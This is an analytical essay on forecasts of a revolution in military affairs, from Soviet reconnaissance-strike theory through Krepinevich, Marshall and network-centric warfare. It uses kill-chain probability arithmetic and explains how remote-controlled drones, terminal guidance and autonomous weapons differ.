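# Forecasts of a revolution in warfare, from Soviet theory to autonomous weapons: what came true and what to believe now

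## How sensors are linked to weapons, and what would count as a revolution

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a large change in how armed forces fight, brought about by a combination of new technology, methods and organisation. Historians use the term for past changes such as the longbow, the aircraft carrier and nuclear weapons. Since the 1970s it has mostly meant one expected change, in which sensors, computers and precision weapons work together so fast and so accurately that older kinds of forces lose their value. Precision weapons are bombs, shells, missiles and drones that steer themselves to a target or that someone steers to it. Soviet theorists wrote about this change first, as *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (Watts, 2011) recounts. They called it a military-technical revolution, and its central element was the "reconnaissance-strike complex", which joined long-range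 sensors, automated command and precision missiles. In 1992 Andrew Krepinevich, a US Army officer working in the Pentagon, wrote an assessment that largely agreed with them, published in 2002 as *The Military-Technical Revolution*. Writers on drones and artificial intelligence now make similar predictions.

Judging such predictions requires some understanding of how information gets from a sensor to a weapon, and a definition of "revolution" strict enough that a forecast can turn out to be wrong.

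### From detection to damage

The sensor-to-shooter chain, or kill chain, is the series of steps from detecting a target to hitting it and checking the result. If a gun is hidden in a wood, for example, a drone's camera first picks up a shape under the trees (detect). An analyst or a piece of software works out that the shape is a gun and whose it is (identify). Someone fixes its position precisely enough for the weapon that will attack it, and updates the position if the gun moves (locate). A commander weighs it against other targets, considers who else is nearby and assigns a weapon (decide). A crew fires (strike). Then somebody looks again to see whether the gun is wrecked (assess, or battle damage assessment). The US Air Force divides the same work into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that time can also be saved in the "seams" between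 the stages.

The chain fails if any step fails, so the chance of a hit is the product of the chances that each step works. If each of the five steps up to the strike works 90% of the time, the chance of a hit is 59%. Spending heavily to raise one step to 99% would increase that only to 65%. If one step instead dropped to 30%, perhaps because the enemy had learned to hide, the chance of a hit would fall to about 20%, even with the other four still at 90%. For the whole chain to work 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 98% of the time.

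*Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* (Adams, Kyer, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does the same calculation for the Air Force's six steps. If three steps each have a 90% chance of success and the other three 80%, the whole chain succeeds 37% of the time. The 90% and 80% are illustrative, not measured. The method does not require the steps to be independent, but each figure must be the chance that a step works once the earlier ones have worked, in the conditions of the actual fight. A missile that hits nine times in ten on a test range may do far worse against an enemy who jams its navigation signals, and in that case the test figure is the wrong one to use.

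Assessment affects the second shot, not the first, so the sum above leaves it out. A commander who cannot tell whether the gun has been destroyed either fires another shell at a wreck or leaves a working gun in the wood.

One way round a weak step is to have more than one path, which Adams and colleagues, like many in the field, call a "kill web". Two complete chains with nothing in common, each succeeding 59% of the time, give an 83% chance that at least one gets through. If both run through a single command post that decides correctly 90% of the time, the chance falls to 79%, and if the post decides correctly only 30% of the time, it falls to about 26%. DST Group's *New Paths from Sensor to Shooter* (2017), an Australian government research report, examines why faster communications should bring a step change in capability when armies have long had networks. Part of its answer is that information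 can reach the shooter by different paths. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a 2026 paper from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the seamless connection of any sensor, any decider and any weapon as still more a guiding vision than a working reality.

### Why a faster step may change little

A chain with more steps is less likely to succeed, both because the chances of success at each step multiply and because the delays add up. A missile launcher that fires and then drives away can be attacked only for a limited time, and every step has to be finished within it. *Calculating the Probability of Successfully Executing the Kill Chain to Analyze Hypersonics* (Rice, 2022) gives an example in which the attacker takes an average of 3 minutes to find the target, 2.5 to fix it, 2 to track it, 1 to choose a weapon and half a minute to strike, for a total of nine minutes. But each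 step sometimes takes much longer than its average, so the attacker needs a window of 12.3 minutes to have an 80% chance of finishing in time.

For a nine-minute window, Rice's equation gives a 57% chance of success. A weapon that cuts the strike time from thirty seconds to fifteen raises the chance to 60%, while halving the time needed to find the target raises it to 71%.

Rice points out that when the window is short, a given saving of time is worth most if it comes from the fastest step. This is correct but easy to misuse, because a step that takes half a minute can be shortened by at most half a minute. If the steps are instead cut by equal percentages, cutting the slowest step helps most at every window for which Rice gives figures, from 2 to 24 minutes.

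Real command centres also have queues. In 1999 the American general John Jumper set the goal of striking urgent targets in "single digit minutes". Newman, Sokoly and colleagues (2005), in *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results*, modelled the process for the US Air Force. They gave times from 8 to 29 minutes, with an average near 20, just to process a proposed target, choose and approve a way of attacking it and send out the orders. They warned that a new system can perform very well and still bring no net gain, because work piles up at the next stage. For one system, which let sensors cue each other automatically, the predicted time saving ranged from 18% to 83% depending on the scenario.

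Other accounts from those years reached similar conclusions. GAO (2001), from the auditors who report to the US Congress, found that much more had to be done to hit such targets faster. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter*, the Americans were better at gathering data than at turning it into usable information. Part of the "decide" step is meant to slow targeting down. The RUSI paper, as UK Defence Journal reports, compares legal and ethical checks to friction, which cannot speed up a moving object, and criticises the team behind a new British targeting network for suggesting that such checks could make targeting faster.

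Speed also matters less for some targets than for others, since a fixed target such as a bridge will still be there the next day. Newman and colleagues cite a count of 842 missions against urgent or newly found targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a campaign for which planners nominated some 30,000 targets.

### Remote control, terminal guidance and autonomy

The steps of the chain also help to separate three things that popular accounts run together as "autonomous" or "AI" weapons.

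An FPV ("first-person-view") drone is a small attack drone whose pilot sees through its camera. A pilot using only remote control finds the target, chooses it and flies the drone into it, and the attack usually fails if jamming cuts the radio link on the way. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone for the last stretch. The pilot still picks the target, typically by marking it on the screen, and the software then keeps the drone on course even if the link drops. This can make the strike step far more reliable while leaving the decision to the pilot. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets with no further human action, so the machine takes over identification and at least part of the decision.

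A weapon that will fire unless somebody stops it still belongs in that last category, even if a human supervisor can veto the attack, because the attack needs no human action. ARI, an American policy group, points out that some air-defence systems already give supervisors only a short time to intervene. It proposes a default pause of five seconds before lethal decisions against people or vehicles, with exceptions for systems that shoot down incoming shells and missiles, where the flight time of the incoming weapon limits how long the system can wait.

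A million remotely piloted drones would be strong evidence for a forecast about cheap precision weapons but almost none for a forecast about autonomy. The simple arithmetic of the chain counts only success and failure, so it treats all failures alike. Hitting a friendly truck is much worse than hitting nothing, and letting software identify targets could change how often each happens.

### Three definitions of a revolution

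Krepinevich's *Cavalry to Computer*, published in The National Interest in 1994, gives the best-known definition of a military revolution. The definition requires four elements: new technologies, a significant number of systems that use them, new operational concepts and new organisation. Together, these fundamentally alter the character and conduct of conflict and produce a dramatic gain in effectiveness, "often an order of magnitude or greater" (tenfold or more).

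Hundley (1999), in *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, defines an RMA as a fundamental shift in military operations that must make a core competency of a dominant player obsolete or irrelevant, create a new core competency in some new dimension of warfare, or both. A core competency is a basic ability on which other capabilities rest. Accurate long-range gunfire was one for battleship fleets until carrier aircraft made it obsolete by fighting at 100 to 200 miles, far beyond the range of any gun.

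Michael Vickers and Robert Martinage's *The Revolution in War* (2004) describes periods of discontinuous change that "render obsolete or subordinate existing means for conducting war" (quoted in Watts).

Watts treats the last two as very close, and Hundley thought his own definition logically similar to Krepinevich's. But a change can meet one definition and not the other. A tenfold gain in bombing accuracy that displaced nobody would meet Krepinevich's measure of size and fail Hundley's test. A crippling cyberattack could pass Hundley's test, as a new competency in a new dimension, while leaving every tank and ship as useful as before. So a revolution does not imply that older forces are obsolete, although many writers infer the second from the first. "Subordinate" is also a weaker claim than "obsolete". Tanks that still fight, but in support of drones, would be subordinate without being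 obsolete.

The 1991 Gulf War shows how much the verdict depends on the criteria. Watts cites a Pentagon advisory panel's estimate that guided weapons were twelve to twenty times as effective as unguided ones per target killed, which is more than an order of magnitude. Yet Krepinevich held that the war did not count as a revolution, because American forces had not dramatically changed their doctrine or created major new organisations. By 2003 the guided share of bombs had risen from 7% to 70%. Krepinevich's *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still called the revolution incomplete, arguing that a real one creates a new kind of warfare and does not merely improve the old kind. That position is defensible, but a forecaster with two tests, effectiveness and organisation, can keep calling the revolution incomplete by citing whichever has not been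 met.

A loose definition can make a forecast unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible event would count against it. In his 1994 essay, Krepinevich wrote that the increase in military effectiveness is "often" "an order of magnitude", so his definition sets no minimum. He also allowed that the new era might arrive in ten to fifteen years or take several decades. Vickers and Martinage described possible futures ranging from a continuation of current trends to an entirely new revolution, and it is hard to think of an outcome outside that range.

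Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon office where Krepinevich worked, wrote in 1993 that the meaning of "the military revolution" "should remain to some extent undefined". He saw it as a hypothesis about the coming decades, which is reasonable for starting research but useless for scoring a prediction. Cooper (1994), in *Another View of the Revolution in Military Affairs*, found that some analysts thought the revolution was about to start, some that it was in progress and some that it was nearly over. Opinions were still as far apart in 2009, when Marshall's office held a workshop on how far the American forces had come. Marshall compared their progress to military change between the world wars and put them short of 1930. Watts reports that one participant put them in the early 1960s. Marshall was asking whether the forces had changed enough to fight an enemy with precision weapons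 of its own, while those who rated progress higher pointed to how many such weapons the Americans now used.

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, objects that the definitions do not identify any revolutionary period since 1918. Watts replies that Biddle reaches this result only by leaving out nuclear weapons. Hundley counts both the German armoured offensives of 1939–40 and carrier warfare as revolutions, so the disagreement is about the past as well as the future.

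Hundley offers the best test, because he named a specific event that would count as a true RMA. American aircraft with guided anti-tank weapons would have to be able to stop an armoured force of division size or more without help from the army's own armour, and do so reliably, in varied terrain and against air defences. As of 1999 this had not happened, and he judged it too soon to tell. He is not quite consistent, since elsewhere in the same book he lists the stealth aircraft and precision weapons of 1991 among his examples of RMAs. His test also leaves room for argument over how to describe a competency, because "fighting tanks with tanks" might become obsolete while "taking ground under fire with armour" does not.

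### Five questions for any forecast

It is more useful, then, to break the word "revolution" into parts and ask about each one separately.

1. Did the technology appear? A working system counts, and a prototype at a trade show does not.
2. Did armed forces field it widely, in something like the numbers the forecast assumed and with units trained to use it?
3. Did it change the results of battles? The evidence has to be ground taken or held, ships sunk, losses suffered or campaigns won. A larger number of strikes is not enough.
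4. Did it make older forces obsolete? Heavy losses do not settle this, since infantry has suffered heavy losses in most wars and no army has given it up. The older force must be unable to do its job, or something else must do the job better.
5. Was the timing right?

By Hundley's account, the answer to the first four questions is yes for carrier aviation. The US Navy began experimenting with aircraft in 1910 and took almost three decades to develop carrier warfare fully. Carriers then decided the major Pacific battles of 1942 and displaced the battleship's guns. Someone who predicted in 1920 that all this would happen by 1925 would have been wrong only about the date, but that is a serious mistake for a government choosing what to build. The nuclear-powered military aircraft, one of Hundley's examples of a failed revolution, never reached the second question.

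The answers often differ, perhaps because the chain's success depends on every step. A sensor or weapon can appear on schedule and spread to every unit, but one weak step elsewhere can keep the results of battles much as they were.

Several kinds of evidence help answer these questions. The forecasters' texts show what they predicted, and studies that grade old forecasts show how often such forecasters are right. Models and trials test parts of the chain from sensor to weapon under chosen conditions, while wars test the whole chain against an enemy who adapts. Purchase records show which forces governments keep paying for.

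## Soviet forecasts, from the 1970s to 1991

The best-known Soviet forecast came from Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who in 1977 became chief of the General Staff, the body that planned the Soviet Union's wars. In May 1984 he told Red Star, the armed forces' newspaper, that new technology would raise the destructive potential of conventional (non-nuclear) weapons "by at least an order of magnitude", according to the English version on the website *The Fab visualizations*. He had in mind automated systems for finding and destroying targets, long-range precision weapons, unmanned aircraft and new electronic controls, but he did not say when this would happen.

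Translators differ over the other half of the forecast. In the website's translation, the change brings conventional weapons "closer, so to speak" to weapons of mass destruction in effectiveness. FitzGerald (1987), in *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs*, translates this as "making them almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction", a much bolder claim. Ogarkov also did not explain how to measure destructive potential. If he meant targets destroyed per weapon, a tenfold gain is quite believable, and the Pentagon panel that Watts cites put the gain from guidance even higher. But a gain of that kind would not show that conventional weapons could do what a nuclear weapon does to an army or a city.

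Other Soviet officers, as FitzGerald shows, compared the two kinds of weapon more concretely, by the tasks they could do, their range and the targets they could attack. Major-General Makarevskiy wrote in 1980 that new conventional weapons could take over many tasks previously reserved for tactical nuclear ones. In 1986 he put the range of conventionally armed missiles at up to 2,500 kilometres. Others listed airfields, command posts and even Soviet nuclear missiles among the likely targets. This version of the forecast is easier to check, because a conventional missile can put an airfield out of action without a nuclear-sized explosion. Colonel-General Makhmut Gareev, a deputy chief of the General Staff, also wrote of a "turning point", and in 1985 he declared that many central propositions of the standard Soviet work on nuclear-age strategy were obsolete.

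This interest in conventional weapons grew out of the conclusion that neither side could escape devastating retaliation in a nuclear war. *Marshal Ogarkov on Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) traces that conclusion to a speech the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave at Tula in 1977, after which Soviet officials held to it consistently. Ogarkov wrote that only "suicides" would gamble on a nuclear first strike. Conventional forces would therefore have to win a European war by themselves.

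Retired officers later described the same shift to John Hines, who interviewed them in the early 1990s for *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, a collection made for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. General Andrian Danilevich, a former aide to Ogarkov who had directed the General Staff's classified study of future operations, said that in the early 1970s the staff expected the conventional phase of a war to last hours or days. By 1977 they expected five or six days. In 1979 they came to believe that the whole first operation, "into France", could stay conventional, and by 1980–81 that the entire war might. This account fits well with FitzGerald's earlier conclusion, drawn from published texts alone, that Moscow made a conventional option its long-term goal in 1977.

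### The two complexes

Soviet theorists expected to gain more from linking weapons to sensors and computers than from any single weapon. Vego (1990), in *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice*, a study for the US Army, describes two such combinations. A reconnaissance-strike complex had an automated system for finding targets and guiding weapons, a mobile ground control centre, precision weapons, and equipment that fixed the complex's own position exactly. Its weapons were aircraft and missiles. A reconnaissance-fire complex did the same work with guns and rocket launchers. Commanders would assemble either kind temporarily for a particular task, and a reconnaissance aircraft could serve more than one complex at once.

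Suppose a NATO tank column is 100 kilometres behind the front and moving towards it. A Soviet aircraft detects it with a side-looking radar, which could reach about 150 kilometres beyond the front line, and sends the data to the control centre. Radio direction-finding posts and special forces behind the lines may add information. A computer compares the target with stored programs and picks the most suitable weapon. Then a missile unit fires, or fighter-bombers receive a new course by automated radio command, and a reconnaissance aircraft checks what they hit. Under the older practice, forces had to scout a target before planning the attack and again just before the strike, by which time a tank unit might have left. The new system was supposed to make that second reconnaissance unnecessary.

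Vego gives a depth of about 50 kilometres for a division's complex, and 300 or 500 kilometres, depending on the source, for those of larger formations. Identifying and destroying a target had to take no more than 6 to 10 minutes, and artillery shells might land within two minutes in good conditions. These figures were requirements that Vego took from a West German journal, not trial results. The time limits were ambitious, since the American air planners whom Newman and colleagues modelled took longer on average over the middle steps alone, although arranging an air strike is a different job from aiming a battery.

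Only some Soviet sensors could have kept up with the 6-to-10-minute cycle. Crews might develop reconnaissance film as late as three hours after landing, and European weather allowed reconnaissance from very high altitude on only 15 to 20 days a year. Some aircraft had television and radar links with almost no delay, so the cycle depended on these links and on ground sensors.

Vego also reports a belief that errors in one part of the system would not much affect the whole, because other parts would make up for them. The Soviet practice of pooling equipment would have provided some spare paths, but all of them ran through a control centre, and Vego considered command and control the most critical part. The belief about errors comes from an East German article about NATO's systems. Throughout the literature, Soviet and East German writers described Western projects, and Western analysts then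 read those descriptions as a guide to Soviet thinking.

### What the theorists predicted

In his 1992 assessment, Krepinevich condensed the predictions into a list, based on Soviet and Russian writings and conversations with Russian officers. The table lists the main predictions, including Ogarkov's, and a result that would count against each.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
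| Conventional weapons become at least ten times as destructive | Guided weapons still need more than a tenth as many rounds as unguided ones for the same result |
| Quality matters more than quantity | Larger, less advanced forces often beat smaller, more advanced ones |
| Front and rear merge, leaving only "targets" and "non-targets" | Troops and depots far behind the line stay much safer than those close to it |
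| Strikes fall across a whole country almost at once | Attackers still have to work through the defences in sequence |
| A defender who waits for the attack loses | Countries absorb the first blow and then hold out or win |
| Non-nuclear strikes can decide a war | Long-range strikes do great damage, and the war goes on until armies or governments settle it by other means |
| A second stage brings lasers, particle beams, high-powered microwaves and robotics | Armed forces keep these weapons in trials or buy only a few |

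Several of the original statements are more hedged than they appear in the table. Long-range strikes "can potentially" bring victory, and a defender who waits will "progressively" lose the ability to prevail. Almost none of the statements has a date. FitzGerald's *Marshal Ogarkov on the Modern Theater Operation* reports that Ogarkov wrote in 1981 that the main weapons systems changed every 10 to 12 years, but that is a rate of replacement, not a deadline for a revolution. Colonel V. Alekseyev did give a date, and his prediction turned out badly. He wrote in early 1986 that precision conventional weapons would fully equip NATO's troops by the end of the decade, but most of the bombs dropped in the 1991 Gulf War were still unguided.

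According to Dima Adamsky's *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, Soviet theorists also thought that the new weapons helped the defence, because a defender with long-range precision weapons could break up an attack while the enemy was still assembling. They expected the distinction between attack and defence to blur, since both sides would use the same weapons for the same purpose. From 1984 the Soviet forces practised large defensive operations of this kind. But a defender benefits only by striking early, perhaps before the war has begun, instead of waiting. Krepinevich's summary accordingly describes pre-emption as possibly the only way to block an attack. If both sides believe this, a crisis becomes much more dangerous whether or not the belief is true.

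Soviet theorists planned for "operational manoeuvre groups", reinforced armoured divisions that would break deep into NATO's rear while missiles and aircraft struck ahead of them. They did not predict that tanks would become obsolete. In Adamsky's account, the old ways of using forces were out of date, but not the forces themselves. The plans required a great many tanks. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked on the General Staff, told Hines they assumed that a counter-offensive would go 500 kilometres in five to seven days, by which time half the tanks would be gone and half of the remaining force would have outrun its supplies.

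The forecast that quality would outweigh quantity also had sceptics at the top of the organisation that produced it. Danilevich told Hines that numbers do matter in a long, large war, citing the Soviet victory over Germany. He also said that Soviet analysts had never understood very well how quality affected the balance of strategic forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, Ogarkov's successor, said in February 1991 that a technically capable opponent would find countermeasures to precision weapons.

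The published texts had several audiences, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. Soviet writers denounced NATO's plans for deep strikes as aggressive, which might discourage Western governments from buying the weapons and helped to justify Soviet spending. FitzGerald adds that they often used "U.S. doctrine" as a stand-in for their own, so a sentence about American intentions might be a warning, a request for money or a description of a Soviet plan. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary from 1977, told Hines that a given statement might be agreed policy, an argument in an internal dispute or one man's opinion.

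Western readers therefore looked for small changes in wording. FitzGerald compared books that Ogarkov published in 1982 and 1985. In the first, Ogarkov wrote that strategic nuclear forces let the leadership "substantially" influence whether a war achieved its aims. In the second, he left those forces out of the passage and wrote that the leadership could influence the war's course and outcome "directly and decisively". FitzGerald infers that Ogarkov now had a purely conventional campaign in mind. Danilevich's testimony makes this likely, but the inference would otherwise rest on little more than a deletion. The interviews also have weaknesses. Many survive only as the interviewer's notes, and the officers were recalling events from a decade or more earlier, on behalf of a state that had lost the Cold War.

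### Why the weaker side theorised first

The Soviet Union had more to fear from precision weapons than anyone else. It planned to attack in successive waves, or echelons, because troops packed together would make an easy nuclear target. The first wave would break through the enemy line, and the later ones would advance through the gap. In the 1970s Western armies began looking for ways to hit the later waves before they reached the front, and in the early 1980s they adopted two doctrines for this, the US Army's AirLand Battle and NATO's Follow-on Forces Attack. NATO saw these as ways to stop the second echelon, but Adamsky shows that the Soviet staff saw them as a threat to its whole method of waging war.

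Fear cannot be the full explanation, though, because the Soviet discussion began in the mid-1970s, before the Western doctrines had taken shape. The General Staff treated the forecasting of war as a science, with its own vocabulary and a heavy reliance on history. Its theorists had already identified two revolutions in the twentieth century, one from mechanisation and one from nuclear weapons. They could also revive "deep operations", Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky's theory from the 1930s of attacking an enemy through the whole depth of its forces at once. Ogarkov wrote an encyclopaedia article on the subject in 1976. Adamsky thinks that this training let Soviet officers see further than their Western counterparts, who saw little more than a new way of attacking the second echelon. That seems right, but the training may also have made them too ready to find a third revolution, since they already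 had a theory of what one looked like.

According to the American sources that Adamsky cites, Soviet analysts also greatly overestimated how advanced American weapons were after studying tests of systems such as Assault Breaker, a project for striking armoured columns deep behind the front. The Soviet military dictionary listed the reconnaissance-strike complex as a "foreign term", while American specialists thought it was a purely Soviet invention.

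The United States encouraged some of this anxiety. In the foreword to Krepinevich's assessment, Andrew Marshall recalls that the Soviets seemed very concerned about the new weapons, and that his Pentagon office concluded it would be useful to increase that concern by investing more in the weapons. Marshall later commissioned the assessment partly to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right. The assessment agreed with them, but they had based much of their case on American programmes, so this agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

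### What the Soviet Union built, and why it fell short

The Soviet Navy started first and came closest to fielding reconnaissance-strike complexes. Over many years it combined missile-carrying submarines, bombers and surface ships into forces aimed at American aircraft carriers, which Vego considers such complexes in all but name. The ground forces followed in the 1980s with self-propelled guns, long-range rocket launchers and the accurate SS-21 missile. Computers had already reached division headquarters by the late 1970s. Ogarkov tested the new ideas in a series of exercises from 1980, and in 1983 the troops practised with both kinds of complex on a large scale for the first time.

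Poor electronics held the whole effort back. According to Vego, Soviet makers guaranteed their small computers to run without error for only 200 hours, while the world standard was 20,000 to 40,000. This matters for a system that depends on computers at every stage. By a rough calculation, if failures are random and come every 200 hours on average, ten computers have only about a 30% chance of all running for a day without failure. At 20,000 hours, the chance is about 99%. Vego put Soviet computing about five years behind the West's and thought the gap in artificial intelligence was wider.

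The causes went back decades. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) describes ministries that would not share their work and a military that built three unconnected warning networks. In 1959 the computer scientist Anatoly Kitov proposed that the armed forces share their information systems with civilian planners, and lost his post and his party membership. The state plan of 1970 called for a 260% increase in computer production. The industry could not deliver it, so the government bought and stole Western computers and gave up most independent development.

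Ogarkov seems to have understood all this. Leese quotes Leslie Gelb, a former American official, who in 1992 recalled an off-the-record talk with Ogarkov in 1983. Ogarkov said that the Soviet Union could not equal the quality of American weapons "for a generation or two", and would never catch up without an economic revolution. He wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution. This is one man's memory of a conversation nine years earlier, but it fits what Ogarkov wrote in the mid-1980s, which was that the new weapons did not yet exist in sufficient numbers and that the old methods might therefore survive.

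The Soviet forces also had problems that better computers would not have solved. Vego found that they gathered plenty of reconnaissance data but had most trouble getting it down to the commanders who needed it. They had few data links, and the specialists who ran the big computer centres stood to lose control if small machines spread. Senior officers also disliked delegating, and a 10-minute cycle is hard to achieve if junior commanders have to wait for permission. Adamsky reports that in Afghanistan the army linked reconnaissance to firepower only in marginal, local operations. But guerrilla war was a poor test of the idea, which the theorists had designed for large armies in Europe.

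Politics did further damage by weakening Ogarkov, the leading advocate of the new weapons. He quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over Afghanistan, air defence and procurement, and lost his post as chief of staff in September 1984. Many Western analysts thought he lost it because he had demanded new technology, but FitzGerald found no sign in Soviet writings of a dispute over technology. Batenin's account in the OSD Net Assessment interviews suggests that both views could be partly right. In his account, the two men fought over who should choose the weapons. Ogarkov wanted the military to decide, while Ustinov backed the party and the arms industry. By 1982 Ustinov was bypassing Ogarkov and dealing with his deputy, so Ogarkov had lost much of his influence over procurement two years before his dismissal.

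Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted to cut military spending, and the economy could not have paid for the programme anyway. Batenin said Gorbachev owned a copy of Danilevich's study but had never read it. He recalled that by 1987 many on the General Staff believed they at last had everything they needed for deep operations. Their plans relied on the SS-20, a nuclear missile that could reach all of Europe and, in Batenin's view, gave them the cover to consider a conventional offensive on that scale. In December 1987 Gorbachev signed the treaty that abolished the missile.

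## American forecasts and their critics, 1992 to 2011

Watts recounts that Andrew Marshall had concluded by 1987 that the Soviet theorists were right. In 1991 Marshall commissioned an assessment from Andrew Krepinevich to check that belief. Krepinevich consulted panels of experts and reported in July 1992 that a strong consensus agreed with the Soviets. In his covering memo to the defence secretary, Marshall called the degree of consensus surprising and wrote that the Gulf War of 1991 had done much to create it. The experts had all just watched the same one-sided war, so their opinions were not independent, and their agreement is weak evidence about wars against stronger enemies.

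### The 1992 assessment

Krepinevich thought the change had probably only just begun and might take "another one or two decades", which would mean it finished between 2002 and 2012. Elsewhere in the assessment he wrote of "several decades", which is too vague to set a deadline. He accepted much of the Soviet view. With enough information and enough long-range precision weapons, an attacker might strike an enemy's "central nervous system" at the outset, without first defeating most of its forces.

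Krepinevich's main addition was the claim that organisation would matter more than technology. In 1940 the French and the Germans both had tanks, aircraft and radios, but the French planned to use them to fight more effectively in the style of the First World War. Britain had pioneered mechanised warfare and had its best-known theorists, but did not build an armoured force like Germany's. Krepinevich saw the same problem in the Gulf War. American forces needed nearly six months to connect their systems well enough to get a fraction of their potential. Tons of maps reached the theatre, yet some commanders worked from grids sketched on paper. He described the result as "state-of-the-art information systems harnessed to antiquated military organizations". He recommended fewer layers of command and direct access to information for junior commanders, but found little evidence that the Pentagon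 was even considering change on this scale.

He also described tanks, crewed aircraft, large surface warships and large satellites as "sunset systems", which would become progressively less central to war. This is a weaker forecast than obsolescence, and he hedged it further. He expected that armour would still have to take and hold ground. He noted that Israel could not give up space on the Golan Heights to fight at long range, and that an enemy might deliberately stay close to American troops to make long-range fire difficult. He advised against scrapping the existing forces soon, and pointed out that Germany had not needed to make every division armoured. His forecast would therefore be correct if tanks and crewed aircraft came to play a supporting role, and missiles and drones the main one.

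The assessment contains good reasons to doubt its own larger claims. Krepinevich warned that decoys, deception and movement could defeat the sensors and guided weapons of the time, and that weather and vegetation could make them much less effective. American forces had shown only a limited ability to hit mobile Scud missiles in Iraq, and had discovered after the war how little they had known about Iraq's nuclear facilities. Battle damage assessment had improved little in decades. A plan to paralyse a country in one blow depends on the "locate" and "assess" steps of the chain, where these failures occurred. An attacker who does not know which targets matter, or whether the first strikes destroyed them, must keep bombing in sequence as before.

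He also did not expect enemies to repeat Iraq's mistakes. He thought the most formidable threat of the next 10 to 20 years would probably be a "streetfighter" state that combined missiles and perhaps nuclear weapons with terrorism and insurgency. It would put its forces among civilians, surround targets with hostages and try to make the war long and bloody. If American troops occupied the country, they might face guerrillas supplied from sanctuaries in neighboring countries. He called this a worst case. It is one of the more specific forecasts in the document and has little to do with precision weapons.

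Other writers defined the revolution less carefully. A 1993 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, defined it as an advance that "renders existing methods of conducting warfare obsolete" (quoted in Jablonsky 1994, *US Military Doctrine and the Revolution in Military Affairs*). That definition makes obsolescence part of the revolution's meaning, when it is only a possible result.

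### Marshall's comparison with the 1920s

Marshall measured progress against the years between the world wars, when armies and navies worked out how to use tanks and aircraft carriers. Watts reports that in 1993 Marshall compared the Gulf War to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where the British first used tanks in large numbers and broke through the German line but could not hold the ground. Marshall wrote that the American forces were "perhaps in 1922". In March 2008 he said they were still "not at 1930", and a year later he refused to revise this.

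By this analogy, fifteen years had brought less than eight years' progress. If the same pace continued, the equivalent of 1939 would arrive in about 2025 at the earliest. Marshall did not make this calculation, and an analogy cannot reliably predict dates, but the result shows how far he had moved from "one or two decades".

Marshall's critics at the 2009 workshop had evidence. As guided weapons replaced unguided ones, the munitions used in an air campaign against Iraq fell from more than 230,000 in 1991 to fewer than 28,000 in 2003. Marshall replied that this was the wrong measure. Iraq and the Taliban had no comparable weapons, so the Americans had used precision to do familiar things more efficiently. He argued that a real test required an opponent with plenty of guided weapons and the networks to aim them, just as Germany's easy victory over Poland in 1939 had revealed little about how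 its army would do against a major power.

The American armed forces can fail that test, because observers can see in peacetime whether they have built new kinds of units and given up old habits. Marshall thought that on the whole they had not. The forecast is much harder to disprove. If every war against a weaker enemy is the wrong kind of war, no result from such a war can count against the forecast, and decades may pass before there is a war between equals. Even then, people could argue over whether the two sides were really equal.

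Even a war between equals would not settle the matter unless someone had predicted beforehand what it would look like. The early theorists mostly imagined rapid, decisive strikes. John Stillion, an analyst who contributed to the 2009 workshops, suggested to Watts and the other participants that mature precision weapons might produce the opposite, a period like 1914 in which firepower stops movement and battles are inconclusive despite heavy losses. Both guesses are reasonable, but a theory that either outcome would confirm predicts neither. Marshall's standard is useful only when applied to a narrower claim, for instance that an army that masses its forces within range of such weapons will lose most of those forces.

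The interwar comparison is also weak because it relies on hindsight. Saying that the United States was in a position like that of 1922 assumes that something like 1939 would follow, but other periods of military experiment led to very little.

### Seeing everything

The boldest American forecast came from Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the mid-1990s. He expected the armed forces to join their sensors, command posts and weapons into a "system of systems", much like the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex but on a larger scale. According to Watts, Owens held that by about 2015 this system could give commanders near-perfect information on everything observable in an area 200 nautical miles square, or some 137,000 square kilometres, enough to cover North Korea. He later suggested that commanders would also know what this information meant. His article *The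 American Revolution in Military Affairs* appeared in JFQ (1995), a journal for officers of all the American services.

This forecast is admirably clear, with a date, an area and a standard of performance. The studies behind it were less helpful. Owens asked Marshall's office to explore the idea in a Korean war set in 2015, and the office ran simulations in October 1994 and June 1995. Owens began by asking what would happen if commanders could see all the signatures on the battlefield. A simulation built on that question can show how much perfect sight would help, but not that anyone will achieve it. By 2011 Watts thought the wars since 1991 gave ample reason to expect confusion and uncertainty to persist.

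More information can also make decisions harder. Jablonsky notes that in the Gulf War new battlefield reports led air commanders to change a fifth of all missions between the printing of the orders and take-off. Some of those changes must have been improvements, but they also made extra work for planners and crews. Jablonsky worried that faster decisions would leave less time to notice ambiguities.

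In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a civilian adviser to the Joint Staff, gave the idea its most famous name in an article called *Network-Centric Warfare*. They argued that fighting power would come less from individual ships, aircraft and tanks than from the network connecting them. Units that shared one picture of the battle could coordinate without waiting for orders, which they called self-synchronisation, and could act too fast for the enemy to respond. They borrowed Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb from the computer industry that a network's value grows with the square of the number of units it connects. Ten units have 45 possible links between them, and a hundred have 4,950.

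However, more possible links between units do not necessarily produce more hits. If units cannot reliably tell a real gun from a decoy, a hundred of them sharing the same mistaken report will coordinate an attack on the decoy. Extra links help when information exists but is not reaching the people who need it, as often happened in 1991. Cebrowski and Garstka also set no date or level of performance by which to judge the network.

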